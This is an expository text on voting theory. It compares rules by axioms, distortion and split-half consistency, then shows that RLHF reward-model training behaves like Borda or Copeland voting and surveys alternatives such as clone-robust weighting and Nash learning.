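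The table's entries also don't show how often a rule fails. In *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025) measured this for rules that elect committees, using both generated and real ballots. Failure rates varied greatly with how voters' preferences were distributed, and neural networks trained to avoid violations committed fewer violations than many well-known rules did. However, the study covers only axioms that can be checked from one set of ballots and its winners. Six of the table's nine columns are for axioms that compare two or more sets of ballots, so measuring those failures means searching for a change that would cause one, as in the study of Alaska's 2022 election.

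### Matching axioms to the setting

One way to choose a rule is to ask which failures could do harm in a particular setting. Independence of clones matters most where anyone may add options, while participation and positive involvement matter most where voting is voluntary.

Reinforcement is most valuable when districts announce their own results before pooling their ballots, because voters can then see that an option won in every district but lost overall. It matters less for the counting itself. Copeland, minimax, Kemeny and the other Condorcet methods that use only margins violate reinforcement, but districts can still count ballots locally and send their margins, ten numbers for five options, to a central office that adds them up. Instant-runoff voting also violates reinforcement, and its local counts can't be combined this way.

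Later-no-harm matters when voters may leave options unranked, because it removes one reason to stop early. It doesn't guarantee full ballots, though. About 30% of the Alaskan ballots named only one candidate, even though ranking a second could not have hurt the first. If voters must rank every option, they can't stop early, so the axiom is irrelevant.

This approach often shortens the list of rules without leaving just one. A federation that pools district votes and lets anyone nominate candidates has good reasons to want both reinforcement and independence of clones, but these conflict for rules that choose without a lottery. The federation has to decide which failure would do more damage.

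### Measuring how bad a choice can be

*Distortion* measures the size of a rule's worst mistake. In the version that allows the clearest comparisons, voters and options are points in a space, for example of political positions, and an option costs a voter the distance between them. Voters rank the options from nearest to farthest. The rule has only the rankings, and its distortion is the worst ratio that any distances consistent with them could produce:

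$$\text{distortion} = \sup \frac{\text{total distance from voters to the chosen option}}{\text{total distance from voters to the best option}}.$$

*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) uses a two-option example to explain why some loss is unavoidable. Half of $n$ voters prefer A, half prefer B, and the rule chooses A. Suppose A and B are one unit apart, A's supporters are halfway between them, and B's supporters are at B. The total distance is $3n/4$ to A and $n/4$ to B, a ratio of 3. If the rule chooses B instead, swapping the positions gives the same ratio. So no rule without a lottery can guarantee a ratio below 3, while tossing a coin in this example gives an average of 2.

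If an option beats or ties the best option head to head, its total distance from the voters is at most 3 times the best option's. To see why, suppose at least half of the $n$ voters prefer W to the best option X, and let $D$ be the distance between W and X. Each of those voters is at least $D/2$ from X, so X's total distance is at least $nD/4$. Choosing W instead of X adds nothing to their distances and at most $D$ to each other voter's, so it adds at most $nD/2$ altogether. That is at most twice X's total, so W's total is at most 3 times X's. This limit applies to a Condorcet winner because it beats every other option. A Copeland winner may lose to X, but then it beats or ties some option that beats or ties X, and a longer argument gives a limit of 5.

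Plurality and Borda do much worse, with a distortion of $2m-1$ for $m$ options, or 19 for ten. Near-copies produce the worst case for both:

- Under plurality, suppose nine similar options share one position with 90% of the voters, who split their first places equally among them. The tenth option, A, needs only slightly more than 10% of the first places to win.
- Under Borda, suppose B is the favourite of nine voters in ten, who all rank A second and eight clones of A below it. If the tenth voter ranks A first, its clones next and B last, A and B tie with 81 points each. A slightly larger share of such voters makes A win.

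If A's supporters are halfway between A and the majority's position, A's total distance is about 19 times the best option's in both cases.

The second column of this table is for voters who sometimes rank a more distant option above a nearer one. Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, assume that such mistakes are less likely when the distances differ more. The figures are for large elections in which the odds of ranking one option above another depend on the squares of their distances from the voter.

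| Rule | Rankings match distances | Noisy rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | $2m-1$ | Grows in proportion to $m$ |
| Borda | $2m-1$ | Bounded, whatever $m$ is |
| Ranked pairs | Grows like $\sqrt{m}$ | – |
| Instant-runoff | Grows at most like $\log m$ | – |
| Copeland | 5 | At most 2 |
| Random dictatorship | 3 | Grows at least like $\sqrt{m}$ |
| Plurality Veto | 3 | Grows at least like $\sqrt[3]{m}$ |

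The first column and the table of axioms rank the rules differently. Ranked pairs satisfies every axiom in that table that Copeland does, plus independence of clones, but its worst case gets worse as options are added, while Copeland's stays at 5. According to *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (2025), 5 is the best possible guarantee for a rule that uses only the winner of each head-to-head contest and no lottery.

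Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah (2020), in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture*, proved that a rule can always achieve a distortion of 3 without a lottery. Plurality Veto, a simpler rule by Kizilkaya and Kempe, also achieves this. Each option starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. The voters then take turns removing one point from the option they like least among those with points left, and the last option to run out wins. On the 55-voter profile from the first section, D or E can win, depending on the order of the voters' turns. So Plurality Veto can fail to elect E, the Condorcet winner, even though it has the best possible guarantee, and it violates anonymity unless the group finds a fair way to handle the order.

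Lottery rules can achieve lower metric distortion. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* presents one with a distortion of at most 2.1248, and no lottery rule can get below 2.11264. The rule extends the game that defines maximal lotteries, which guarantee a distortion of at most 3. GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6 Astra supplied the main ideas for its analysis.

These guarantees depend heavily on the assumptions about voters. With noisy rankings, Copeland has a better guarantee than both random dictatorship and Plurality Veto. The order changes again if we drop distances and suppose instead that each voter divides one unit of value among the options. With $n$ voters and $m$ options, a plurality winner has at least $n/m$ first places, each worth at least $1/m$, so its total value is at least $n/m^2$ out of a possible $n$. No rule without a lottery can improve on this factor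 of $m^2$ by more than a constant factor. Borda guarantees nothing. If half the voters rank A C D B and half rank B C D A, it elects C, which is worth nothing if everyone values only their favourite.

Distortion therefore explains why plurality is risky when many similar options compete, but it cannot rank the rules for every purpose. A group that uses distortion to choose a rule must first decide whether distances describe its members' preferences and how reliable those members' rankings are.

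### Twenty-two experts vote on voting rules

A group could instead vote on which rule to use. *And the loser is... Plurality Voting* (Laslier, 2011) reports such a vote, held at a workshop of voting theorists in Normandy in 2010. The 22 voters chose which rule their town should use to elect its mayor. Each could approve as many of the 18 rules as they liked, and they approved 3.55 on average.

| Approvals | Rules |
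|---|---|
| 15 | Approval voting |
| 10 | Instant-runoff voting |
| 9 | Copeland |
| 8 | Kemeny |
| 6 | Two-round runoff, Coombs |
| 5 | Minimax, majority judgment |
| 4 | Borda |
| 3 | Black's rule (the Condorcet winner if there is one, otherwise the Borda winner) |
| 2 | Score voting, Nanson |
| 1 | Leximin (which protects the least satisfied voter), two Condorcet rules that often leave several winners |
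| 0 | Plurality, two more Condorcet rules of that kind |

The clearest result is that nobody approved plurality, although it ties for the most "Yes" entries in the table of axioms. Approval voting's win is harder to interpret, because some participants had a large electorate in mind and others a city council. The participants also put the list of rules together informally, and it included neither ranked pairs nor Schulze. William Zwicker, who suggested holding the vote by approval, approved many rules partly because he wanted the group to condemn plurality.

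The experts also disagreed about what a rule should do. Laslier ranked score voting first and gave it 100 points out of 100, because he thinks a strong minority preference should sometimes outweigh a weak majority one. Felsenthal, who thinks it is impossible to compare the strength of different people's preferences, ranked score voting last of the 18 rules and approval voting sixteenth, two places below plurality. Discussion might have revealed more about this disagreement than the vote count did.

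Choosing a voting rule by vote also requires a voting rule, which leads to a regress. Nicolaus Tideman, the inventor of ranked pairs, thought approval voting was a reasonable way to gauge support but would have wanted rankings and more time for a collective judgement. Moshé Machover approved only Condorcet methods and thought majority rule should govern the choice, but someone who doubts majority rule has no reason to accept that.

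The regress is worse if voters already know what each rule would choose. On the 55-voter profile, plurality elects A, the two-round runoff elects B, instant-runoff voting elects C, Borda elects D, and any Condorcet method elects E. If voters care only about the result, they will rank these five rules exactly as they rank the five options. Each rule would then select itself, so the vote on rules would repeat the original disagreement.

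Economists call a rule *self-selective* if it chooses itself when used to vote on which rule to adopt. Semih Koray proved in 2000 that, with three or more options, the only rules that are neutral, respect unanimity and select themselves against every possible list of rivals are dictatorships. So whether a rule always selects itself is not a good test of it, and approval voting's victory in a vote by approval is only weak evidence for it. A vote on rules makes more sense before anyone knows the options or the likely winners. The experts were close to that position, since they were choosing a rule for unspecified future elections.

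### Comparing two halves of the electorate

*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* proposes choosing the rule that gives the most similar results when the same process is repeated. Most groups vote only once, so the method imitates a repetition:

1. Divide the voters at random into two groups.
2. Apply every rule on an agreed list to each group separately.
3. For each rule, count the pairs of options that its two rankings put in opposite orders, with half a point for a pair that ties in either.
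4. Repeat with new random divisions, and choose the rule with the lowest average.

Suppose equal numbers of voters rank A B C, A C B and B C A, and we are choosing between plurality and antiplurality, which elects the option with the fewest last places. Each option has the same number of last places overall. When the voters are split into two groups, if A has more last places than B in one group, it must have fewer in the other, so the two antiplurality rankings can match only if they contain ties. Plurality produces more agreement because A and B nearly always each have more first places than C in both groups. The two groups' rankings disagree on an average of at most 1.3125 pairs of options under plurality when there are at least six voters, compared with at least 1.5 under antiplurality.

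When the researchers generated ballots from Condorcet's noise model, the method selected Kemeny, the maximum-likelihood rule for that model. It also selected the maximum-likelihood rule for ballots from the Plackett–Luce model, without information about which model had produced them. In 21 of 25 real American city elections held under instant-runoff voting, at least one rule produced no disagreement in the ten random divisions tested, but it was not always the same one. In some of these elections, instant-runoff voting was the least consistent rule.

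The method can also be used to assess reforms. Formula One changed its points system in 2003 and 2010, and the rankings of drivers were more consistent after each change. For proposals to use a telescope, disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.364 when reviewers' scores were averaged and 0.409 when only the highest score counted, which is evidence against letting a single enthusiastic reviewer decide.

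But a rule can be consistent and still choose badly. Suppose we take 100 copies of each ballot in the 55-voter profile and compare only the winners in the two halves. The paper suggests this variant for single-winner elections. Plurality elects A in both halves practically every time, while a Condorcet method elects different options in about 18% of divisions because E beats D so narrowly. Plurality does better on this test, although two thirds of the voters rank A last. Consistency is a reasonable way to choose among acceptable rules, so the group should first remove any rule whose failures it could not accept. For example, if every rule on the list is Condorcet-consistent, the combined procedure is too.

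A method that picks among voting rules can violate some axioms even when every rule on its list satisfies them. For example, even if every rule is monotonic, moving an option up some ballots can change which rule the method picks, and the new rule may rank that option lower. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* proves that this problem affects every anonymous method of picking rules that also treats reversed ballots symmetrically. Such failures were rare in the paper's experiments.

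### Choosing the rule after the vote

Anyone who saw the 55 voters' ballots before choosing a rule could make any of the five options win. This is a decisive objection to choosing a rule informally after the vote. The 2025 method is less open to abuse because the group commits to a procedure beforehand, which its designers argue would stop an incumbent from changing the rules to stay in power.

The commitment has to cover every detail. Whoever lists the rules can leave out an inconvenient one, and the measure of disagreement can also affect the choice. Finding the best scoring rule for even one division of the voters is NP-hard, so in practice the method samples random divisions. If two rules are almost equally consistent, an organizer could resample until the preferred one comes out ahead. Publishing the list, the measure and the source of randomness before the vote would prevent this. Voters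 could still try to influence which rule the method picks, which the paper leaves for future work.

It is safer to apply the method to ballots from past elections and fix one rule before the next election, so that nobody can choose the rule knowing who would win under it. However, voters may fill in their ballots differently under a new rule, so its consistency on old ballots is an imperfect guide to how it will perform.

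## The voting rule hidden in reward-model training

The usual way to train an AI system on people's judgements is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, which has four steps:

1. Annotators see a prompt with two responses from a language model and pick the better one.
2. The developers build a *reward model*, a function that gives each response to a prompt a score, called its reward. It is usually a language model adapted to output a number.
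3. They fit the reward model to the comparisons with the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability that an annotator prefers x to y is $\sigma(r(x) - r(y))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Each comparison that x wins against y adds $-\log \sigma(r(x) - r(y))$ to a total called the loss, and the fit makes the loss as small as possible.
4. They train the language model to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty for moving far from its earlier behaviour.

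In voting terms, the responses to a prompt are the options and the annotators are the voters. The comparisons estimate what share of annotators prefer each response to each other one, though they don't give complete rankings. These shares are equivalent to margins, which are enough to compute rules such as Borda and Copeland. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every response has one true score and that annotators differ only by chance. If they actually disagree about what makes a response good, fitting the model still combines their conflicting preferences into a single score for each response.

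### Why the fitted rewards follow Borda

Suppose annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, and there are so many comparisons that we know the exact share $P(x,y)$ of annotators who prefer x to y. Suppose also that the reward model can give each response any score, whatever scores the others have. Then the fitted rewards rank the responses by Borda score.

To prove this, write the loss as

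$$L(r) = -\sum_{x \neq y} P(x,y) \log \sigma(r(x) - r(y)).$$

When the reward of x rises slightly, the loss changes at the rate

$$\sum_{y \neq x} \big[\sigma(r(x) - r(y)) - P(x,y)\big].$$

At the minimum this rate is zero for every response, so

$$\sum_{y \neq x} P(x,y) = \sum_{y \neq x} \sigma(r(x) - r(y)).$$

The left side is x's Borda score divided by the number of annotators. The right side is the fitted model's prediction of the same quantity, so the model gets each response's average win rate right even if it gets individual pairs wrong. Adding one half to both sides, as if x had tied with itself, turns the right side into the sum of $\sigma(r(x) - r(y))$ over all responses y, including x. This sum is the same increasing function of $r(x)$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score always has a higher reward.

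The equation that sets predicted win rates equal to actual ones is much older than RLHF. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), Halpern, Micha and colleagues trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. Those early versions assumed that preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model. Anderson and colleagues related the method to Borda voting in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

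The five-voter clone example from the section on Borda illustrates the theorem. Three voters rank the options A, B, B2, and two rank them B, B2, A. With the lowest reward set to 0, the fitted rewards are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for B2.

| Pair | Voters who prefer the first option | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against B2 | 60% | 78% |
| B against B2 | 100% | 82% |

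The two percentages for A add up to 120 in both columns, as the theorem requires. But the model predicts that most voters prefer B to A, when in fact 60% prefer A to B.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the same preferences with colours, using blue for A, red for B and green for B2. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on 2,048 comparisons by simulated voters and asked it to choose a favourite colour. After RLHF it almost always answered red. When they left green out of the comparisons, it almost always answered blue. When the voters' preferences formed a symmetric majority cycle, it settled on green, although nothing in the preferences favoured green over the other two.

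B's lead over A in reward is small, but the last step of RLHF can magnify it. If this step works perfectly, it multiplies each response's original probability by a number proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty for changing behaviour. If the language model was equally likely to produce A and B before this step, B becomes 1.4 times as likely as A with $\beta = 1$, and 21 times as likely with $\beta = 10$.

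Some developers might choose Borda deliberately because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, it favours responses that do reasonably well against many others over responses that divide annotators. Critics reply that this rewards blandness. Borda can also give too little weight to a minority with a strong preference. *Distributional Preference Learning* gives the example of low-income students who care strongly about receiving information on Pell Grants, a form of US federal student aid.

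Comparisons alone cannot fix this, because they don't show how strong the preferences are. Suppose two annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, each with their own rewards, and together they choose x over y 75% of the time. Both might value x about 1.1 points more than y, or one might be indifferent and pick at random while the other values x 20 points more. The average difference is 1.1 points in the first case and 10 in the second, but the data look the same. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that every method of fitting rewards can therefore be arbitrarily far from the annotators' average reward, even with two annotators, two responses and unlimited data.

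### Majority labels and Copeland

Developers sometimes ask several annotators about the same pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent AI systems use these majority labels. With them, each $P(x,y)$ becomes 1 or 0, so a response's total in the theorem is the number of head-to-head votes it wins, and the rewards follow Copeland instead of Borda.

On the 55-voter profile from the first section, D gets the highest reward when the model is fitted to individual comparisons, but E, the Condorcet winner, gets the highest reward when it is fitted to majority labels. In the five-voter example, fitting to majority labels puts A first. In the four-option example, fitting to individual comparisons gives the order B, D, A, C. Fitting to majority labels puts A and B in a tie for first, 1.1 points ahead of C and D, which also tie. D drops because its 13-vote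 win over A now counts no more than B's 3-vote win over D.

Majority labels can leave the reward model with no best fit. If one response wins all its comparisons, the loss keeps falling as that response's reward grows. Developers can solve this by adding a small penalty for large rewards. Procaccia and colleagues show that with a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the average win rate of a response x equals the model's predicted average plus $\lambda r(x)$. That sum increases with $r(x)$, so the rewards still rank the responses by average win rate.

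One result seems to contradict the Borda theorem. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary RLHF is Condorcet-consistent when each pair of responses has only one label, as is common in practice. They suggest this explains why RLHF works well despite violating so many axioms in theory.

The two results are compatible because Xiao and colleagues define the Condorcet winner by the recorded comparisons. If each pair has one label, a recorded Condorcet winner is a response that won every comparison. Such a response also has the highest Borda score in the recorded data, so it gets the highest reward under both results. But it may not be the response that most people prefer.

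Suppose we draw a voter at random from the five-voter example to label each pair, with a new draw each time. B always beats B2. B also has a 40% chance of beating A, which would make B the recorded Condorcet winner. A has a 36% chance of beating both others, and the remaining 24% of the time the labels form a cycle. Training finds the recorded Condorcet winner whenever there is one, but that winner is more likely to be B than A, the real Condorcet winner.

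The single-label result also treats each pair separately, but a real reward model gives similar rewards to similar responses. Single labels on many similar pairs therefore work much like many labels on one pair. The fit then averages over annotators who disagree, so Borda probably describes it better. Developers who want Copeland need several annotators for each pair and a majority vote before the fit, as Xiao and colleagues recommend.

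### Paraphrases as clones

Borda's weakness with clones matters more for language models than for most elections, because the options are texts sampled from a model. The same answer can appear many times in slightly different words, and how often it appears depends on the model's output probabilities, not on annotators' preferences. These near-copies are harder to find than exact copies, which are easy to remove.

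In the seven-voter example from the section on Borda, A gets the highest reward, just ahead of C, because A beats B so heavily. If the model produces A in four wordings, and voters split evenly between any two of them, A's average win rate falls from 64% to 56%, because its large win over B is now a smaller share of its comparisons. C's stays at 57%, so C now gets the highest reward, although no voter has changed their mind about the three answers.

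Procaccia and colleagues call a method *robust to approximate clones* if adding a response very similar to an existing one barely changes any of the rewards. They prove that the standard fit is not robust, and propose correcting this by weighting the loss. Their method represents each response as a point in a space where similar texts are close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights.

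In one of their examples, the space is a square with responses at three corners, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a near-copy of the last response, the two have a combined weight of 0.42 and the others have 0.34 and 0.24, so the near-copy mostly takes weight from the original. With this weighting, the fitted rewards follow each response's average win rate, counting each opponent by its weight. In the seven-voter example, A stays ahead of C if A's four wordings share the weight that A had alone.

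They also tried both methods on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the answers and played three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. With the standard loss, answers about romance had the highest average reward at first, but answers about art overtook them when the researchers added near-copies. With the weighted loss, the rewards hardly changed. Each answer appeared in only one comparison, so having one label per pair did not protect the standard method from clones. The test does not show how common the problem is, because the researchers built the dataset to contain clones, and they say ordinary answers to this prompt would probably be more balanced.

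The weighting works only as well as its measure of similarity. Two solutions to a sum may differ by one digit and be rated very similar, although one is right and the other wrong. The weighting also protects only against clones that annotators like about equally. In the five-voter example, every voter prefers B to its clone B2. Even if A has half the total weight and B and B2 split the other half equally, B's weighted win rate is 57.5% and A's is 55%, so B still gets the higher reward.

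### When a unanimous preference loses

The Borda theorem assumes that each response's reward can be set independently to any value. A real reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared, so it calculates rewards from features of the text. Changing one response's reward then changes the rewards of others. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of numerical features, and training can adjust only the weights.

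Ge and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that this restriction can break even the Pareto property. A linear reward that minimizes the loss can rank y above x even though every annotator prefers x. This can happen with the Bradley–Terry loss and many others. It cannot happen when each response's score can be set independently, because an option that everyone prefers to another always has a higher Borda score.

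Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the failure in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* with a small example that needs only one annotator. For instance, there could be three responses with two features each, and an annotator who weights the features 0.5 and 1.

| Response | Features | Value to the annotator | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| C | −0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.094 |
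| B | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The annotator ranks response A first, C second and B third. Suppose the squares of the fitted weights must add up to 1, which limits how large the rewards can get. The best-fitting weights are then about 0.998 for the first feature and 0.055 for the second, and they rank C below B. Weights in the same proportions as the annotator's would rank all three responses correctly, but their loss is 1.68, compared with 1.34 for the best fit.

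The fit ranks C and B in the wrong order because their features are so similar that correcting the order would hardly reduce the loss. A's features are far from both of theirs, so widening A's lead reduces the loss much more. The fit widens it by putting nearly all the weight on the first feature.

Without the limit on the weights, the fit could match a single annotator's preferences by making both weights very large. Disagreement among several annotators has a similar effect to the limit. If some prefer x to y and others prefer y to x, a large difference in reward between x and y produces a high loss, whichever has the higher reward. The original counterexample, which has six responses and two groups of annotators of unequal size, therefore needs no explicit limit.

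A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the Pareto property can also fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or the output of a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width, if its parameters have a suitable limit. Three annotators are enough in both cases. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the type of network behind language models. But the counterexamples need more responses as the reward model becomes more flexible. For polynomials of degree $d$, the proof uses $d(d+1)+2$ responses, which is 8 for degree two and 112 for degree ten. It places them very precisely, so the theorem isn't evidence that such failures are common.

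Unanimity is also rare among large numbers of annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy think the Pareto property matters more when developers judge responses by a few written principles and treat each principle as a voter. If the property is violated then, a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another could still get a higher reward.

Better data can restore the Pareto property for linear rewards. Subtracting one response's features from the other's gives each comparison a direction and a length. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the property holds if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have the same length, provided that at least two annotators weigh the features differently. If the lengths vary, covering all directions evenly does not guarantee the property. Developers can easily rescale the lengths, but covering all directions evenly may require reweighting the comparisons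 or collecting new ones.

Even with such data, the rewards can contradict the majority ranking when the head-to-head results form one. The researchers doubt that this is always a fault. If 51% of annotators weigh the features one way and 49% another, following the majority on every pair means ignoring the 49% completely, and a shift of two percentage points would reverse the result. Someone who wants a compromise between the two groups would reject the requirement to follow the majority ranking.

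### When a linear reward can follow the majority

Sometimes no linear reward can satisfy the axioms, whatever the loss. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) give the example of three responses whose single feature has the values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can only rise or fall as the feature increases, so it can produce only two of the six possible rankings. If a majority prefers the middle response to each of the others, no linear reward can rank it first.

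They also give a general test. For each preference the reward must match, subtract the features of the less preferred response from those of the preferred one. A suitable linear reward exists unless some combination of these differences, with multipliers that are nonnegative and not all zero, adds up to zero. In the example, the differences are 1 and −1, which cancel. With $d$ features and at most $d+1$ responses, a linear reward can produce any ranking, unless the features line up in a special way, such as three responses whose features lie on a straight line. Real datasets usually contain far more responses than features.

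Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a separate adjustment to each response's linear reward and look for the smallest total adjustment that satisfies the axioms. When majorities form a cycle, they drop enough of them to break it. The adjustments don't help score new responses, so another version of the method also penalizes mistakes made by the linear part alone.

They tested this version on data from an experiment in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements. Each trial used 500 questions, 2,000 statements and 768 features. The ordinary Bradley–Terry fit reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. The linear part of the new method reversed 0.4% and 1.7%. Since both methods used the same features, a linear reward could have avoided most of the Bradley–Terry reversals, which came from the loss. The researchers measured these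 rates on the same rankings they used for fitting, so the results don't show which method would do better on new statements.

### From the theorems to real training

The colour experiment nearly meets the conditions of the Borda theorem, with one prompt, three possible answers and about 2,000 comparisons. Real training data are much sparser. A response may appear in only one comparison, and the reward model has to generalize to new responses, new prompts and people who were never asked. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) argues that such differences affect how we should interpret results from voting theory, and it restates several axioms to suit RLHF.

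The theorem also takes the list of options as given, but a reward model's features determine which responses it can tell apart. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) separates two sources of error. If the features are too coarse, different responses get the same reward even when annotators clearly prefer one. Richer features reduce this error but can reveal more majority cycles, which no set of scores can fit. In tests with rankings of jokes and sushi and with comparisons of chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. With coarse features, training in effect applies the voting rule to groups of similar responses, so even a perfect fit may not show which individual response has the highest Borda score.

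Ordinary reward-model training therefore tends toward Borda, but Borda may not describe a particular AI system exactly. This tendency matters most on questions that divide people. If nearly all annotators prefer the same response, Borda and Copeland both choose it, and the main remaining risk is that the reward model generalizes badly.

Even where RLHF follows Borda closely, the effect on average satisfaction may be modest. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* finds that RLHF can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one if the training responses are distributed like the original model's output. When the two distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it stays moderate unless the difference is extreme. This makes average usefulness less of a concern, but a response that most people prefer can still lose.

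In all these results, the electorate is also limited to the annotators. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if the labels come from an unrepresentative group of contractors, the trained model does not reflect society's preferences. Replacing Borda with another rule would not change that, because people who don't label the comparisons have no vote under any rule.

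## Selecting one AI behaviour from many people's rankings

Developers who want to replace the Borda-like rule used in ordinary training have to choose one that suits conditions different from those of an election. A language model can produce any number of responses, many of them nearly identical, and each rater compares only a few. The raters are only a sample of the people the system will serve, and the result must also apply to new prompts and responses.

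### Which axioms gain weight

Pairwise comparisons from many people show how large each majority is, so developers can use them to compute Borda, Copeland, minimax, ranked pairs or maximal lotteries. The comparisons don't show how many people rank each response first, which plurality, instant-runoff voting and random dictatorship require.

Independence of clones gains the most importance here, because the number of near-copies depends on how developers sampled the responses. But the axiom is weaker than developers need. It applies only when every voter ranks the clones next to each other, and few voters will do that with two wordings every time. Exact copies don't affect maximal lotteries, but Halpern and colleagues note that a near-copy can change the lottery however close it is to the original. The Pareto property matters too, because a reward model with limited features can violate it,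 although the property applies only when raters are unanimous, and large groups seldom are.

Some other axioms matter less for AI systems. Participation and positive involvement protect people who decide whether to vote, but developers usually recruit and pay their raters. These two axioms matter again if a system learns from ratings that its users volunteer. Later-no-harm doesn't matter when a ballot compares only two responses, and reinforcement matters less when there are no districts that announce their own results. Ties are less of a problem for a system that answers the same question many times, since it can alternate between the tied responses. Ordinary training deliberately violates neutrality, because it penalises moving far from the model's earlier behaviour and so favours responses the model already tends to give.

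### Three policies and a second wording

Suppose 100 people rank three policies for how an AI system responds when users ask whether voting should be compulsory. Under policy A it sets out the arguments on both sides, under B it gives its own view with reasons, and under C it declines to answer. From best to worst, 46 people rank the policies B A C, 34 rank them A B C and 20 rank them C A B. A is the Condorcet winner, beating B by 54 to 46 and C by 80 to 20.

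Next, we add B2, which is policy B in different words. Everyone ranks B and B2 next to each other, and 70 people prefer the original wording.

| Rule | A | B | B2 | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda, without B2 | 134 | 126 | – | 40 | A |
| Borda, with B2 | 188 | 196 | 156 | 60 | B |
| Approval of the favourite policy, in both wordings | 34 | 46 | 46 | 20 | B and B2 tie |
| Approval of the favourite policy, in the preferred wording only | 34 | 32 | 14 | 20 | A |
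| Approval of the top two policies, in both wordings | 100 | 80 | 80 | 20 | A |

Under Borda, adding the second wording, B2, makes B win, although nobody has changed their mind about the policies. Ranked pairs elects A with or without B2. Under approval voting, B2 doesn't change which policy wins if people mark both wordings alike, but the winner depends on how many policies they approve. Approval ballots have a practical advantage, because a rater can judge one response at a time.

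Ranked pairs protects less well against wordings that are not exact clones. Suppose B2 adds that reasonable people disagree, and six of the people who ranked A first now put B2 above it. B2 then beats A by 52 to 48, creating a cycle in which A beats B, B beats B2, and B2 beats A. Ranked pairs discards B2's win over A, the smallest in the cycle, and still elects A. If nine people instead of six make the change, B2 beats A by 55 to 45. A's win over B is now the smallest, so ranked pairs discards it and elects B, although 54 people still prefer A to B.

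Such small differences are also hard to measure. If the 100 people are a random sample, A's 54–46 lead over B could easily be due to chance. About 600 people would have to compare A with B to bring the 95% margin of error down to four percentage points. Any rule that depends on a close head-to-head vote needs that much data on the pairs that decide the result.

### Nash learning

*Nash learning from human feedback* uses a model trained to predict which of two responses people will prefer, instead of giving each response a single score. Developers then train the language model against opponents based on its earlier versions, aiming for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average. For one prompt, and without a penalty for changing behaviour, the result is a maximal lottery. In the example with nine changed ballots, that lottery gives A a probability of 69%, B 17% and B2 14%, so A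 remains the usual answer.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a model with RLHF, and it answered red even though most of the simulated voters preferred blue. They report that a model trained towards a maximal lottery follows the majority.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the two methods by distortion, here the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of the trained model. They assume that every user has their own utilities between 0 and 1 and compares responses according to the Bradley–Terry model. A parameter $\beta$ measures how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. With unlimited data, Nash learning has a distortion of exactly

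$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 1.1 when $\beta$ is 1 and 2.5 when it is 5. For large $\beta$ it is about half of $\beta$.

The proof depends on the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve, which is steepest where two responses are equally good and flattens as the difference grows. Let $U(x)$ be the average utility of x, and let $\ell = (\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac{1}{2})/\beta$ be the curve's average slope per unit of $\beta$. The share of users who choose x over y is then at most

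$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \beta\left(\tfrac{1}{4}U(x) - \ell\,U(y)\right).$$

The Nash lottery wins at least half the time against any other mix, including the best mix, which has the highest average utility. The term in brackets therefore cannot be negative when x is drawn from the Nash lottery and y from the best mix. So the best mix has at most $1/(4\ell)$ times the average utility of the Nash lottery, which is the formula above.

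No method can guarantee a better ratio if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose $\beta$ is 5 and 1% of users value response A at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 99% value A at 0 and every other response at about 0.004. The minority chooses A almost every time, while the majority leans only slightly against it, so users as a whole split evenly between any two responses. The data therefore don't reveal that A is worth about 2.5 times as much on average as any other response. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons from each person can reveal much more, under some assumptions about the structure of preferences.

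Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF, the Borda-like method, has a distortion of at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, twice the figure for Nash learning. Their upper bound for RLHF is the square of the Nash formula. Alipour's later bound, for voters who submit noisy rankings of all the options, is only twice the Nash formula.

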